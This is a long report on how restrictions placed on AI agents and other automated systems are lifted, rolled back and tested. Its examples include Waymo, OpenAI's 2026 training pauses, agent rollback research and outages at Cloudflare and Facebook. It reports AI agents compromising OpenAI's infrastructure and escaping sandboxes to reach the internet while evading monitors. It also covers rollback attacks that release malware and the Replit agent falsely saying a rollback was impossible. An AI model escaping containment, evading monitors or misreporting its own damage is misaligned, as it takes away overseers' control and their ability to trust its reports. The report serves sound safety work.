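AutoSpies's count starts on 1 October. If August and September had no incidents, those 61 days would have put the upper limit at 3/61 a day, or about one incident every 20 days. From October, the cars averaged one every three or four days. The two months without incidents would have been a poor guide to what followed, perhaps because incidents come in clusters or because conditions changed. Waymo expanded its Californian service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and the locations of roadworks change.

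The three incidents on 9 November, in which nobody was hurt, also show what can happen when a restriction is late. They came after the two incidents that the DMV cited and two days before anyone took the cars off the freeway.

California's DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after incidents in construction zones, but the evidence it requires to lift the order covers more than construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, and the DMV will then decide whether freeway driving can resume. The DMV hasn't announced a passing standard or a review date, so it is free to weigh whatever evidence Waymo provides, but Waymo can't know how much is enough.

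Driverless freeway testing is also barred, so the evidence has to come from simulation or from cars with a person at the wheel. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists in the driving seat. If the specialists took the cars through 300 separate closures without needing to intervene, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 per cent, and 3,000 closures would lower it to 0.1 per cent. Engadget suggests these tests may take place only outside California. If so, the DMV would have to judge how well results from Phoenix apply to US 101.

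The restriction does fairly little harm compared with the hazard. Passengers have longer rides, and Waymo may lose some of them to human drivers, but a car that enters a work zone at speed can kill a road worker. A latch is therefore the right kind of restriction. The decision Waymo made by itself in July is more doubtful.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI stopped and restarted parts of its research twice in the second half of 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran the isolated environments its models use in training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. It also paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet.

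The two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release fell in this period. OpenAI quickly restored a limited way of running code, then lifted the other restrictions one workload at a time. Some work on Astra, the most capable of the new models, continued between 20 July and 6 August, but most of its computing power went to runs meant to test the security improvements. These runs were in effect a supervised trial, since the repaired environment had to contain a real model.

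On 7 August, OpenAI imposed a further restriction after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack capability. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Each workload could resume once it was moved to a secure environment, so teams did not have to wait for one another. Safety and alignment research had priority in the move. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

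Researchers moved most of the computing power freed by the restriction to other models. In the week after 7 August, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. A restriction of this kind on one model can therefore last quite a long time without leaving a laboratory's machines idle. For the same reason, it does little to slow the laboratory's training as a whole. Slowing all training would require a limit on total computing power.

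Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for highest-priority alerts, a run needs evidence to continue. Producing that evidence takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

The rule was tested on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside service and the run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was one of the highest priority, that was five times as long as the rule allows. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports, based on the company's account, that staff had expected the run to stop automatically, and that its failure to do so caused confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it. Someone eventually stopped it by hand. Stopping by default is only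 useful if there is a working mechanism to carry it out, or a person who knows that the decision is theirs and does so.

OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), dates the incident and the pause to 20 September and the return to 1 October, which matches the 11 days OpenAI gives elsewhere. The pause can look longer because news of the return came out only in late October. The pause on the other models may have begun slightly after 20 September, because the incident report describes it as a later decision.

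In the incident report, OpenAI also set a more exact release condition than the confidence it required in its other statement. It would confirm that it had closed the gap and have testers attack the system again. It used teams of AI agents as the attackers. According to The Tribune, the agents found weaknesses that let them leave their restricted environments and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting.

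Testers can learn more from an attack of this kind than from a clean record of the same length, because they look for failures instead of waiting for them. But OpenAI said only that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route might remain, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. If an easy one remains, safety depends on someone stopping the run in time, which is the step that went wrong in September.

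OpenAI judged this evidence itself, whereas Waymo has to satisfy the DMV. Outside evaluators have looked at some of OpenAI's other safeguards. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

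The September incident had also undermined the reasoning behind the earlier return. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe enough to run, had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company now includes large-scale attacks by its own agents in the safety case and reserves computing power to repeat them continuously, so that testing may reveal weaknesses that arise later.

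During training, OpenAI's models now practise browsing on a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the bar on internet access is to stay until OpenAI's safeguards justify wider access, but the company has not said what would justify it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a staged release after training, first for research, then to employees and then to the public, with a safety review before each step.

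OpenAI says that training and most testing don't need the live internet, so keeping the bar on live access may not hinder them much. But if a model has used only stored pages, there is no record of how it behaves on websites that respond to its actions. If OpenAI wants to lift the bar, it will have to collect that evidence in small supervised trials or rely on what the models do after release, when a mistake could affect many more people.

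## What has to be restored

Suppose the vendor reproduces the forty schedule changes, repairs the agent and satisfies the water utility's release condition. One command restores the login, but the agent may still be unfit to work, and the utility may still have damage to repair.

### Three meanings of "reversible"

Someone who calls a restriction reversible may mean that people can lift it, that they can return the component to a known good state, or that they can undo the effects of the component's actions and absence.

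The utility can lift its restriction without restoring everything else. Suppose the network fault also froze the level reading from the hilltop tank at nearly empty. The agent saved a note that the tank was leaking and asked a brewery by email to stop drawing water, and the brewery had to throw away a batch of beer. Six weeks later, an engineer restores the agent's login. The note is still in the agent's memory, so the agent plans every schedule around a leak that never existed. Deleting the note would solve that problem, but it would not replace the beer or recover the money the utility spent on extra electricity while the agent was off.

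In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of returning an AI agent to a saved state. A rollback restores the saved parts of the agent but may leave other parts unchanged, and it does not change the outside world. This mixture may never have existed before, which can be dangerous even if every saved part is intact. In one example, a coding agent removes malware from a set of files, scans them and records that they passed. A rollback then restores the infected files but keeps the scan result, so the agent releases the malware as verified. Wu and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind on Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and also caused a double payment in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents.

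### What an agent's state consists of

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, divides an agent's state into its model, memory, tools and skills, and the workflow that connects them. Anyone restarting an agent after a pause also has to deal with its credentials and queued work.

| Part of the state | At the utility | What goes stale in six weeks |
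|---|---|---|
| Model version | The trained model that drafts schedules | Its sense of normal demand, if summer has begun |
| Instructions | Standing orders, such as minimum tank levels | Any rule the operators have changed since |
| Memory | Notes, summaries and demand records | Notes on equipment that crews have since repaired; six weeks of records are missing |
| Credentials | The login and any one-off approvals | Expired keys, and approvals for situations that have passed |
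| Tool settings | The list of pumps and the format of commands | Names and formats, if the control system has had an update |
| Queued work | Schedules, orders and messages not yet sent | Almost everything |

Few systems save everything that has to be restored. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems and found three kinds. LangGraph and similar toolkits save the conversation, the progress of the task and the pending steps, but not the files the agent works on. Coding agents such as Cline save the files but not the running programs. E2B, which provides isolated cloud machines, saves both files and running programs. None of them can save physical conditions, such as the water level in a tank.

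Saved copies may also not go back far enough. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 per project. If an agent saved one an hour and a fault took a day to notice, no copy from before the fault would be left.

### A complete revert

Before anyone changes anything, the utility's engineers copy the agent's logs, memory and queue, along with the forty schedule entries, to storage the agent can't write to. Chen and colleagues recommend quarantining a faulty item and recording where it came from before deleting it, because deletion could destroy evidence that investigators need to reconstruct the incident.

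The engineers should not rely on the agent's own account of the damage. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a customer's live database and then reported that a rollback was impossible. The customer tried one anyway and got the data back. In another incident, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI tried to move a user's files into a new folder. It failed to create the folder, proceeded as if it had succeeded, and destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it worked from a record of events that had never happened. Vanlightly concludes that the same failure can cause the damage and spoil the repair, so recovery may need tools and people outside the agent.

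Next, the engineers choose which saved version to restore. The monitor raised the alarm on Saturday, but the logs show that the tank reading froze on Thursday, so the newest memory without false readings is Wednesday's. They need only the memory from Wednesday, along with the model that the vendor has since repaired and the current instructions and list of pumps. Because this combination has never run before, they try it on a copy of the control system first.

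Then they issue new credentials and cancel the old ones. Wednesday's memory may contain an approval that the agent has since used. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on restoring agents from saved states, describes how a dishonest employee could exploit this. The employee gets a manager's single-use approval for a deletion and lets the agent carry it out, then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and directs it to do something else. To prevent this, the control system needs its own list of used approvals, which rolling back the agent doesn't change.

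Reconciling the work people did by hand may take longest. During the six weeks, the operators moved the start time of one pump because neighbours complained about the noise. If the engineers restored Wednesday's schedule in full, that change would disappear. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this problem on small text files. Restoring the whole file erased a colleague's later work in all eight tests that included any. They also tested a three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current one. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in the four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs. Where both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The utility's engineers merge the schedules in the same way, and load six weeks of tank levels and manual settings into the agent's records.

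The queue holds three jobs from Saturday. The pump schedule is out of date, so the engineers discard it. A monthly report never went out, so the agent can write it again. The third job is an order for chlorine, and the log doesn't show whether the supplier received it.

Running that job again could produce a second delivery, so the engineers phone the supplier. In the *ACRFence* tests, an agent restored to a point just before an irreversible action repeated the action in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 trials without a restore. An agent can also repeat an action without a restore. *UndoBench* (2026) describes an agent that doesn't know whether a charge went through, tries again and charges the account twice. A supplier's computer might recognise an exact duplicate, but according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, an agent produces slightly different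 requests after a restore, so they count as new ones.

Finally, the agent returns to work in stages. It starts with a read-only login and then gets control of a tenth of the pumps. The gateway also accepts only one new schedule per pump per hour.

### When the old state contains the old fault

If the retry fault had been in the agent's software since installation and the vendor had not repaired it, every saved copy would contain the fault. With a network that fails four times a year, an agent restored from one of those copies would produce another burst after about three months on average.

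Whether a rollback helps depends on where the fault is. A rollback removes a false note from memory if the engineers go back far enough, but the note will return if the sensor is still frozen. A fault in the model or its software needs a repair, or a limit that makes it harmless. The gateway's new rule would limit the fault by letting through at most one change per pump, however many the agent sent. Even an unrepaired old version may be a better choice than a new one, since the operators already know its faults.

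Some researchers propose restoring the agent's environment while keeping what it learned from the failure. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates three decisions: when to review the work, where to resume, and what should survive the rollback. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, then adds a memory of the earlier attempts so the agent can try something different.

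This works only if the right information survives. In the malware example, the surviving scan result caused the harm. The utility could sensibly keep descriptions of what went wrong, such as "a frozen sensor can look like an empty tank". Its engineers should drop anything that describes the present or grants permission, such as "the hilltop tank is leaking", until someone has checked it again.

### Copies of the faulty state

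The note about the leak may have spread before anyone noticed it. Suppose the agent copied it into a weekly summary, derived a rule from it (fill the hilltop tank first) and sent the summary to a second agent that plans repairs. If the engineers delete only the original note, the rule still affects every schedule. The next week, the repair agent reports that a crew is looking for the leak, which puts the false information back in the first agent's memory.

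Chen and colleagues argue that a rollback has to reach everything that came from the faulty item, including summaries, search indexes, skills, workflow rules, permissions, cached plans, shared documents and downstream agents. Engineers can repair only the copies they find, so they should state which stores they checked and which they couldn't reach.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted or corrected items in agents' memories, or changed a tool that the items relied on, and then checked whether later actions still used the old information. With six existing memory systems, between 92.4 and 99.7 per cent of those actions still used it. Their own method withdraws everything that depends on the faulty item, rebuilds what it can from sound sources, and restores only the rebuilt items that pass a test.

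With this method, no later action used outdated information, because the method withdraws every affected item at the start. That withdrawal requires a complete record of which items came from which. The method also loses knowledge. On one of the two benchmarks, only 22 to 45 per cent of the candidates for repair returned to service, depending on the type of change. On the other, as few as 5 per cent returned after a deletion.

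Without such records, the utility's engineers would have to discard everything the agent had stored since Thursday, including many good notes. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective method that marks an item as affected only if a recorded dependency connects it to the faulty item.

Most agent designs fall far short of this. Only 27 of the 435 works in *Always-On Agents* offer any rollback mechanism, and Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing derived state.

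### Five classes of reversibility

Rolling back an agent can't undo its effects on the outside world, so it helps to know before each action how hard that action would be to undo. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of action, each with a default rule on when an agent may act alone. The last column applies the classes to the utility.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
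| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Read a tank level |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a private draft after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Order chlorine that the utility can return for a fee |
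| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and physical equipment | Ask every time | Start a pump |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Email the brewery |

The classes rank actions by how hard they are to undo, not by how much harm they do. Starting a pump is in R3 because it changes the state of physical equipment, so by default the utility's agent would need approval for every hourly schedule. The utility could lower the class with a documented reason, for example that an operator can stop any pump within a minute. It could not lower the class of the email, because the rules forbid lowering the class of any action that discloses information to outsiders.

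Waghmare and Sufi built a program that applies the classes, and labelled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 of the other 203 in R4. AI helped with both the labelling and Sufi's review of 150 of the labels. Sufi rated 148 tools and agreed with the label for 75. When Sufi disagreed, it was usually because the action seemed harder to undo than the label implied. Of the 31 tools in R1, Sufi agreed on one and rated the other 30 harder to undo.

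Some of these disagreements come from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might notice a change. But an agent may make changes in class R1 without asking, so a company that trusted the original labels would be relying on 30 undo procedures that one of their authors came to doubt.

Experiments in the same paper show how an undo procedure can fail. Deleting a newly created database table returned the database to its starting state but also erased a row that someone had since added. In Git, a program that tracks versions of files, the documented way to undo a saved change worked in ordinary cases but lost the markers of a merge in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The tests did not cover people or programs making changes during the rollback.

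Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their rules would have required approval. In 29 runs, an attack had achieved its goal and the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their rules would have required approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule that distinguishes only reading from writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule. However, their rules caught the 11 additional actions only because they treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, their rules also caught 18. The replay is therefore stronger evidence for watching for leaks than for the five classes, and neither has been tested with working agents.

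### Compensation

When nobody can restore the earlier state, the next best thing may be compensation, which means taking a second action to offset the first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) combines compensation with rollback. Before an agent takes an action with outside effects, the system saves a checkpoint and specifies an offsetting action. To roll back, it carries out the offsetting actions for everything the agent has done since the checkpoint, then restores the agent's saved state. Software engineers call a series of steps with paired offsetting steps a saga.

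Suppose the utility's agent reacted to the false leak by booking a repair crew, ordering a valve and emailing the brewery. A rollback would cancel the crew, return the valve for a fee and send the brewery a correction, but the correction would arrive too late to save the beer. The utility would still have a small bill and an annoyed customer, so the rollback would not return it to the state it started in.

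Tallam accepts that some actions have no adequate compensation, and would require explicit authorisation before an agent takes them. A bank's agent would need a person's approval before making a transfer, because the bank can't silently reverse one. A software release is easier to reverse, because deployment systems can usually restore the previous version.

Compensation is harder when several agents work at once. If another agent has planned road closures around the repair crew's visit, cancelling the crew makes the closures pointless. Tallam suggests detecting such conflicts but doesn't say how. Compensation also requires permission to act. At the utility, the monitor revoked the agent's login, so the agent can't cancel its own orders. A person or a separate program needs permission to cancel them, along with the list of offsetting actions.

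Tallam tested a partial version of the design with simulated agents, measuring its decision speed, its handling of delegated permissions and the integrity of its records. None of the measurements covered a rollback, so the compensation scheme is only a proposal.

### Restrictions designed for reversal

The amount of repair also depends on how the restriction began. The MI9 scheme by Wang and colleagues has four levels of containment to avoid sudden shutdowns, which can corrupt an agent's state. At the mildest level, the agent keeps working under closer observation, and people check its riskier decisions. At the next, it may finish its current task but not plan another. The third takes away some of its tools or replaces them with read-only versions. The strictest moves it to an isolated environment, where simulated tools give realistic replies but do not affect the outside world.

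These levels preserve work that may not be worth preserving. Letting the utility's agent finish its current task would be a mistake if the task was the burst of forty changes. Isolation could also damage the agent's memory. The agent would receive confirmation of schedules that no pump had followed and might store the confirmations as facts, leaving it as misinformed as Gemini CLI was about its missing folder. The engineers would have to discard whatever it had stored while isolated.

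Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, using logs written by a language model. MI9 detected 99.8 per cent of violations and blocked 58 per cent of attempts as they happened. The evaluation did not measure how much work survived containment or whether the agents could resume it, so that part of the design is untested.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) builds reversal into automated network defence. The system looks for intruders who use stolen credentials to move from one machine to another, and recommends countermeasures. When it acts alone, it may use only reversible countermeasures, such as quarantining a mailbox. For every action it proposes, it must also write a script to reverse it. The script goes on the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click.

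It helps if the system writes the script for undoing a restriction before applying the restriction. If it can't, the action is probably irreversible and a person should decide whether to take it. With the script, the analyst who lifts the restriction also doesn't have to work out how to do it. But the script may be out of date when someone runs it, so it should first check whether anyone has changed the mailbox's settings during the quarantine.

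Vallabhaneni and colleagues classify ending a user's live session as reversible, presumably because the user can log in again, but any unsaved work is lost. They classify disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although someone can reconnect it. They are also inconsistent about when the system may act alone. In one passage they allow reversible countermeasures after an automatic check, but in another they require a person's approval for every change to the infrastructure.

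Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested detection and speed, but they report no test in which anyone ran a reversal script. On recorded network data, 91 per cent of the system's detections were correct. If each detection led to a countermeasure, about one in eleven countermeasures would restrict a legitimate user or machine, and someone would have to reverse it.

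## Making sure a revert works when needed

When an analyst clicks on one of SENTINEL-RL's reversal scripts during an incident, it may be the first time anyone has run that script, so it may contain an undetected fault. Even a working script is useless if the analyst can't log in to the machine that stores it. Internet companies and a space agency have published detailed accounts of both problems, mostly from systems without AI.

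### Locked out at Facebook

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went down for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). Facebook (2021) traces the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the fibre network that links its data centres. A command meant to measure the backbone's capacity disconnected all the data centres. Facebook has a tool that checks such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

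An automatic restriction then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses of machines. If a site's DNS servers lose contact with the data centres, they withdraw the announcements that tell the rest of the internet how to reach them. This makes sense when only one site has a bad connection, because users' queries can go to a healthy site. That day all the sites lost contact together and withdrew their announcements, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they still worked.

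The engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate "out-of-band" network was down too. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where they lost more time because the company had made the sites hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access.

After repairing the backbone, the engineers still had to increase the load gradually. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all the traffic could have caused new crashes. The engineers had practised a gradual return in "storm" drills, in which Facebook takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and this practice helped. But no drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone, so they had never rehearsed gaining access without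 it.

### Rules for the revert path

Facebook's engineers could not repair the network without using it. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar problem on 18 November 2025, when an update to an AI component brought down much of its service for about two hours and ten minutes. The component was a classifier that learns from traffic to identify bots. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the outage to a change in a database's permissions, so the model was not at fault.

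Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains what slowed the recovery. The company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems were down because they depended on others that had failed. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed.

Whoever lifts a restriction should have a separate means of access that doesn't depend on anything the restriction can switch off. For example, the water utility's monitor might respond to a suspected intrusion by shutting down the login server. If the administrators use the same server, they can't restore the agent or anything else. The utility can look for such problems by listing everything a revert requires, including networks, logins, phones and door locks, and checking whether the restriction could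 disable any of it.

Some dependencies are harder to spot. Meta (2026) found one while preparing to cut the power to a whole region of data centres. The shutdown signal also stopped the scheduler that coordinated the shutdown, so some services never received the signal. Meta's engineers now let the control services ignore power-related shutdown signals. They also keep a recovery kit for restarting the control services if each is waiting for another to start.

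Separate access requires emergency credentials, which engineers call "break glass" access. Cloudflare had them in November but later reported that only a handful of people could use them, and with few tools. It has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services.

Any emergency credential can be stolen. Facebook concluded that its tight security was worth the slower recovery, which is reasonable for a company that faces attackers every day and hopes to lose its whole network very rarely. The utility could reduce the risk by limiting what the emergency credential can do, for example by allowing it only to restore the agent to a read-only login, so that a thief would gain little from it.

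More than one person should be able to use the credential. If the utility can reach any given administrator 80 per cent of the time, and their absences are independent, it can reach at least one of three 99 per cent of the time. If a release needs two of the three, this falls to 90 per cent. Requiring two approvals is probably worth the delay when a wrong release could poison the water, but not when it could only raise the electricity bill.

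The utility should also limit how much its monitor can restrict at once. InfoQ (2024) quotes AWS as saying that its internal controls shift traffic away from at most one zone at a time. A similar limit at Facebook might have kept some DNS servers reachable. The websites would still have been down, but some of the engineers' tools might have worked.

If the agents at 200 pumping stations all looked faulty in the same minute, the cause would probably be something they share, so the utility might let the monitor cut off only 20 of them without a person's approval. The limit would do harm if an intruder really had taken over all 200, so the person on duty must be able to override it quickly.

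### A killswitch that caused an outage

Cloudflare's next outage came on 5 December 2025, while its engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They were gradually raising the limit on how much of a web request's body Cloudflare's firewall holds in memory for inspection, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size and wasn't needed at the time, so they turned it off with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a firewall rule. They followed the standard procedure for the killswitch, which had helped in several earlier incidents.

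The killswitch had never before been used on an "execute" rule, the type that the testing tool depended on (Cloudflare, 2025). Most firewall rules pick out some traffic and then block it, log it or let it skip a check, but an execute rule runs a further set of rules. The killswitch skipped the rule as intended, but later code still tried to read the results that the rule would have produced. Because there were none, the code failed and visitors got an error. The fault had been in the code for many years.

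The affected customers accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. The change reached every server within seconds because the system that distributed it didn't use gradual rollouts. It went out at 08:47 UTC, and automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back a minute later, about 25 minutes after the outage began.

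*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) still strongly favours killswitches, because systems eventually behave unexpectedly and operators then need ways to change them while they are running. The outage is a reason to test killswitches more widely rather than remove them, which would leave operators with fewer options in the next emergency.

Cloudflare halted all changes to its network until it had better ways to roll them back. It now releases most internal configuration changes gradually, and software monitors the effects and automatically reverses bad changes. If a server receives a configuration it can't read, it keeps the last one that worked. If the bot classifier has no usable configuration at all, traffic passes without a score. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 staff practised using the emergency access.

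A gradual rollout would probably have limited the December outage to a small share of customers. It would not have revealed the fault before those customers were affected, because the killswitch had never been tested on an execute rule.

In March 2023, a security patch restarted the Linux software that managed network connections on Datadog's machines, and machines lost their connections (Datadog, 2023). In newer versions of that software, a restart deleted routing rules that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, relied on. Nobody had noticed the fault because Datadog never restarted the software. An AI component that has run for months without a restart could have a similar fault, and its operators would first see it when they restarted the component to lift a restriction.

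### Hitomi's emergency mode

An untested emergency mode can also destroy the system it is meant to protect. Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory launched in February 2016, had a mode called safe hold, in which it would stop observing, turn its solar panels towards the Sun and wait for commands from the ground. Neither this mode nor the fault that triggered it involved AI.

The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency, JAXA, reconstructs what happened to the Hitomi satellite on 26 March. After the satellite turned towards a new target, its control software wrongly calculated that it was rotating at about 22 degrees an hour. The software used spinning wheels inside the satellite to cancel this nonexistent rotation, which made the satellite rotate. The wheels slowly approached their limit, and about six hours later the software switched to safe hold, which steers with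 thrusters.

The thrusters had the wrong settings, which operators had uploaded on 28 February after Hitomi extended a long boom that changed its balance. The operator preparing the settings had to change certain negative numbers to positive ones by hand, but was doing this work for the first time, without a manual, and didn't know about that step. A colleague was supposed to run a simulation, but the spoken request didn't make clear that the new settings had to be verified, and nobody verified them. JAXA made no final check either.

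When Hitomi's thrusters fired to stop its rotation, they sped it up. JAXA calculates that the solar panels could break off if the rotation reached about 150 degrees a second, around 25,000 times its earlier speed. The satellite broke up roughly half an hour after entering safe hold.

The wrong settings had been on board for 27 days. When JAXA later tested them in a simulation, the satellite spun out of control there too, so running one in February would very probably have revealed the mistake. A live test of safe hold would also have revealed it, but might have destroyed the satellite.

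### Kinds of test

The test that needs the fewest resources is a desk exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. A simulation runs the revert on a model or copy of the system. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something to see how the system responds. In scheduled practice, staff restrict and restore the real component while it is in live service.

| Test | Example at the utility | What it can find | What it can miss |
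|---|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise | Staff talk through Saturday's block and its release | Nobody is responsible for the release | A command that doesn't work |
| Simulation | Engineers restore the agent on a copy of the control system | Wrong settings, or steps in the wrong order | Anything the copy lacks, such as an expired key |
| Fault injection | Engineers stop the monitoring server during a test block | A revert that depends on that server | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
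| Scheduled practice | Operators block and restore the real agent on a quiet afternoon | Missing people, keys or permissions | Problems that arise only in a worse incident |

If the utility's staff had talked through their alarm procedure for half an hour, they would have found that it had no steps for bringing the agent back. Discussion would not have revealed the fault in Cloudflare's killswitch, however, because everyone involved would have expected the switch to work.

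*Nexus* (Chang, 2026), a paper on running AI agents across cloud servers and local devices, tests leases on OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. Each route in the router's table of routes to agents disappeared after five seconds unless something renewed it. In ten trials, software renewed the route every two seconds, and in another ten the renewals stopped. Checks every half second for 12 seconds in each trial gave 240 observations per condition.

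The renewed routes were present in all 240 observations. Without renewal, each route was present in the first ten checks and absent in the other 14. The first absence came 5.004 to 5.289 seconds after registration, including the delay of the check.

The leases expired on time, but the 240 observations without renewal came from only ten leases. With no failures in ten trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of leases that fail to expire is 26 per cent. The experiment also covered only the router's table and included no calls to agents, so it doesn't show that an agent stops receiving work once its route expires.

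Another experiment in the same paper restarted the routing software, which lost its routing table while the agent's software kept running. In six trials, the agent's software was not allowed to register again, and none of 900 calls over the next 30 seconds succeeded. In six others, it registered again when it found its route missing. Service returned within a second each time, and 890 of 900 calls succeeded. Renewal alone couldn't restore a route that the router had lost, so a company that had tested only expiry and renewal would have missed this failure.

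### Practice runs at Amazon

AWS customers can move their traffic out of a troubled zone themselves (a zonal shift) or let AWS do it automatically (zonal autoshift). AWS requires practice runs for zonal autoshift, according to its *Zonal autoshift in ARC*. Each week, it restricts the live application by moving traffic out of one zone for about 30 minutes and then moving it back.

Several safeguards limit the harm from a practice run. Since 2025, AWS has checked before each run that the application's capacity is balanced across its zones, according to AWS's *ARC zonal autoshift practice now supports on-demand runs and balanced capacity pre-checks* (2025). The customer must set at least one alarm that goes off if the run hurts performance, and can set others that prevent a run during an incident. If an alarm goes off during the run, AWS stops it and returns traffic to all the zones.

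The customer also needs spare capacity. In an example from AWS's *Best practices when you configure zonal autoshift*, an application that needs 30 servers runs 45, with 15 in each of three zones, so that any two zones can carry the load. The customer pays for the 15 extra servers all year. Similarly, a utility pays to keep its operators in practice so that they can take over from an agent.

A practice run tests the fallback better than the return, because the remaining zones have to carry real traffic but the zone that gets its traffic back was healthy all along. After a real failure, that zone might have lost data or missed an update. If the utility blocked its agent for half an hour every week, it would likewise learn little about restoring an agent that had been off for six weeks. It could learn more by occasionally restoring a copy of the agent from a six-week-old backup.

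### What a year of clean drills proves

A year of weekly drills without a failure does not rule out a fairly high failure rate. By the rule of three, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate after 52 clean drills is 3/52, or 5.8 per cent (5.6 per cent by exact calculation), so roughly one revert in 18 could still fail. A revert path that fails once in 50 attempts has a 35 per cent chance of passing all 52 drills. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 clean drills, or nearly six years.

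Only completed drills count towards the estimated failure rate. AWS's *When ARC schedules, starts, and ends practice runs* distinguishes a failed run from an interrupted one, which might end early because a real emergency has begun. If eight of the 52 runs were interrupted, the other 44 would give an upper limit of 6.6 per cent on the failure rate.

The calculation also assumes that future reverts will resemble the drills. Cloudflare could have used its killswitch on blocking rules every week for ten years without learning how it would behave on execute rules. Its firewall had at least four types of rule, and its network ran two versions of the software that applied them. Testing each of the eight or more combinations once would probably have found the fault, because the code failed every time it met the faulty combination. The utility should also vary its drills, by changing who is on duty,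 which part of the system is down and how long the agent has been off.

### Measuring reverts

An organisation can judge its reverts by how long they take, how much they restore, how often they fail and how often it has to restrict the component again.

The time to revert runs from the decision to lift a restriction until the component is back in service in a known good state. It excludes the time before anyone decides, which was six weeks at the utility. An organisation should record both periods, because delays in each need different remedies. A faster restore command wouldn't have helped the utility, which needed somebody to make the decision.

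Published timelines rarely include the time when someone decided to revert. According to Cloudflare's record of the December outage, it declared the incident after three minutes, engineers reversed the change 21 minutes later, and the reversal took another minute to spread. Cloudflare said its security systems slowed the response in both November and December, so better access would probably have saved more time than faster distribution. Averages can mislead when most reverts take a minute and one takes six hours, so the organisation should also report the longest time.

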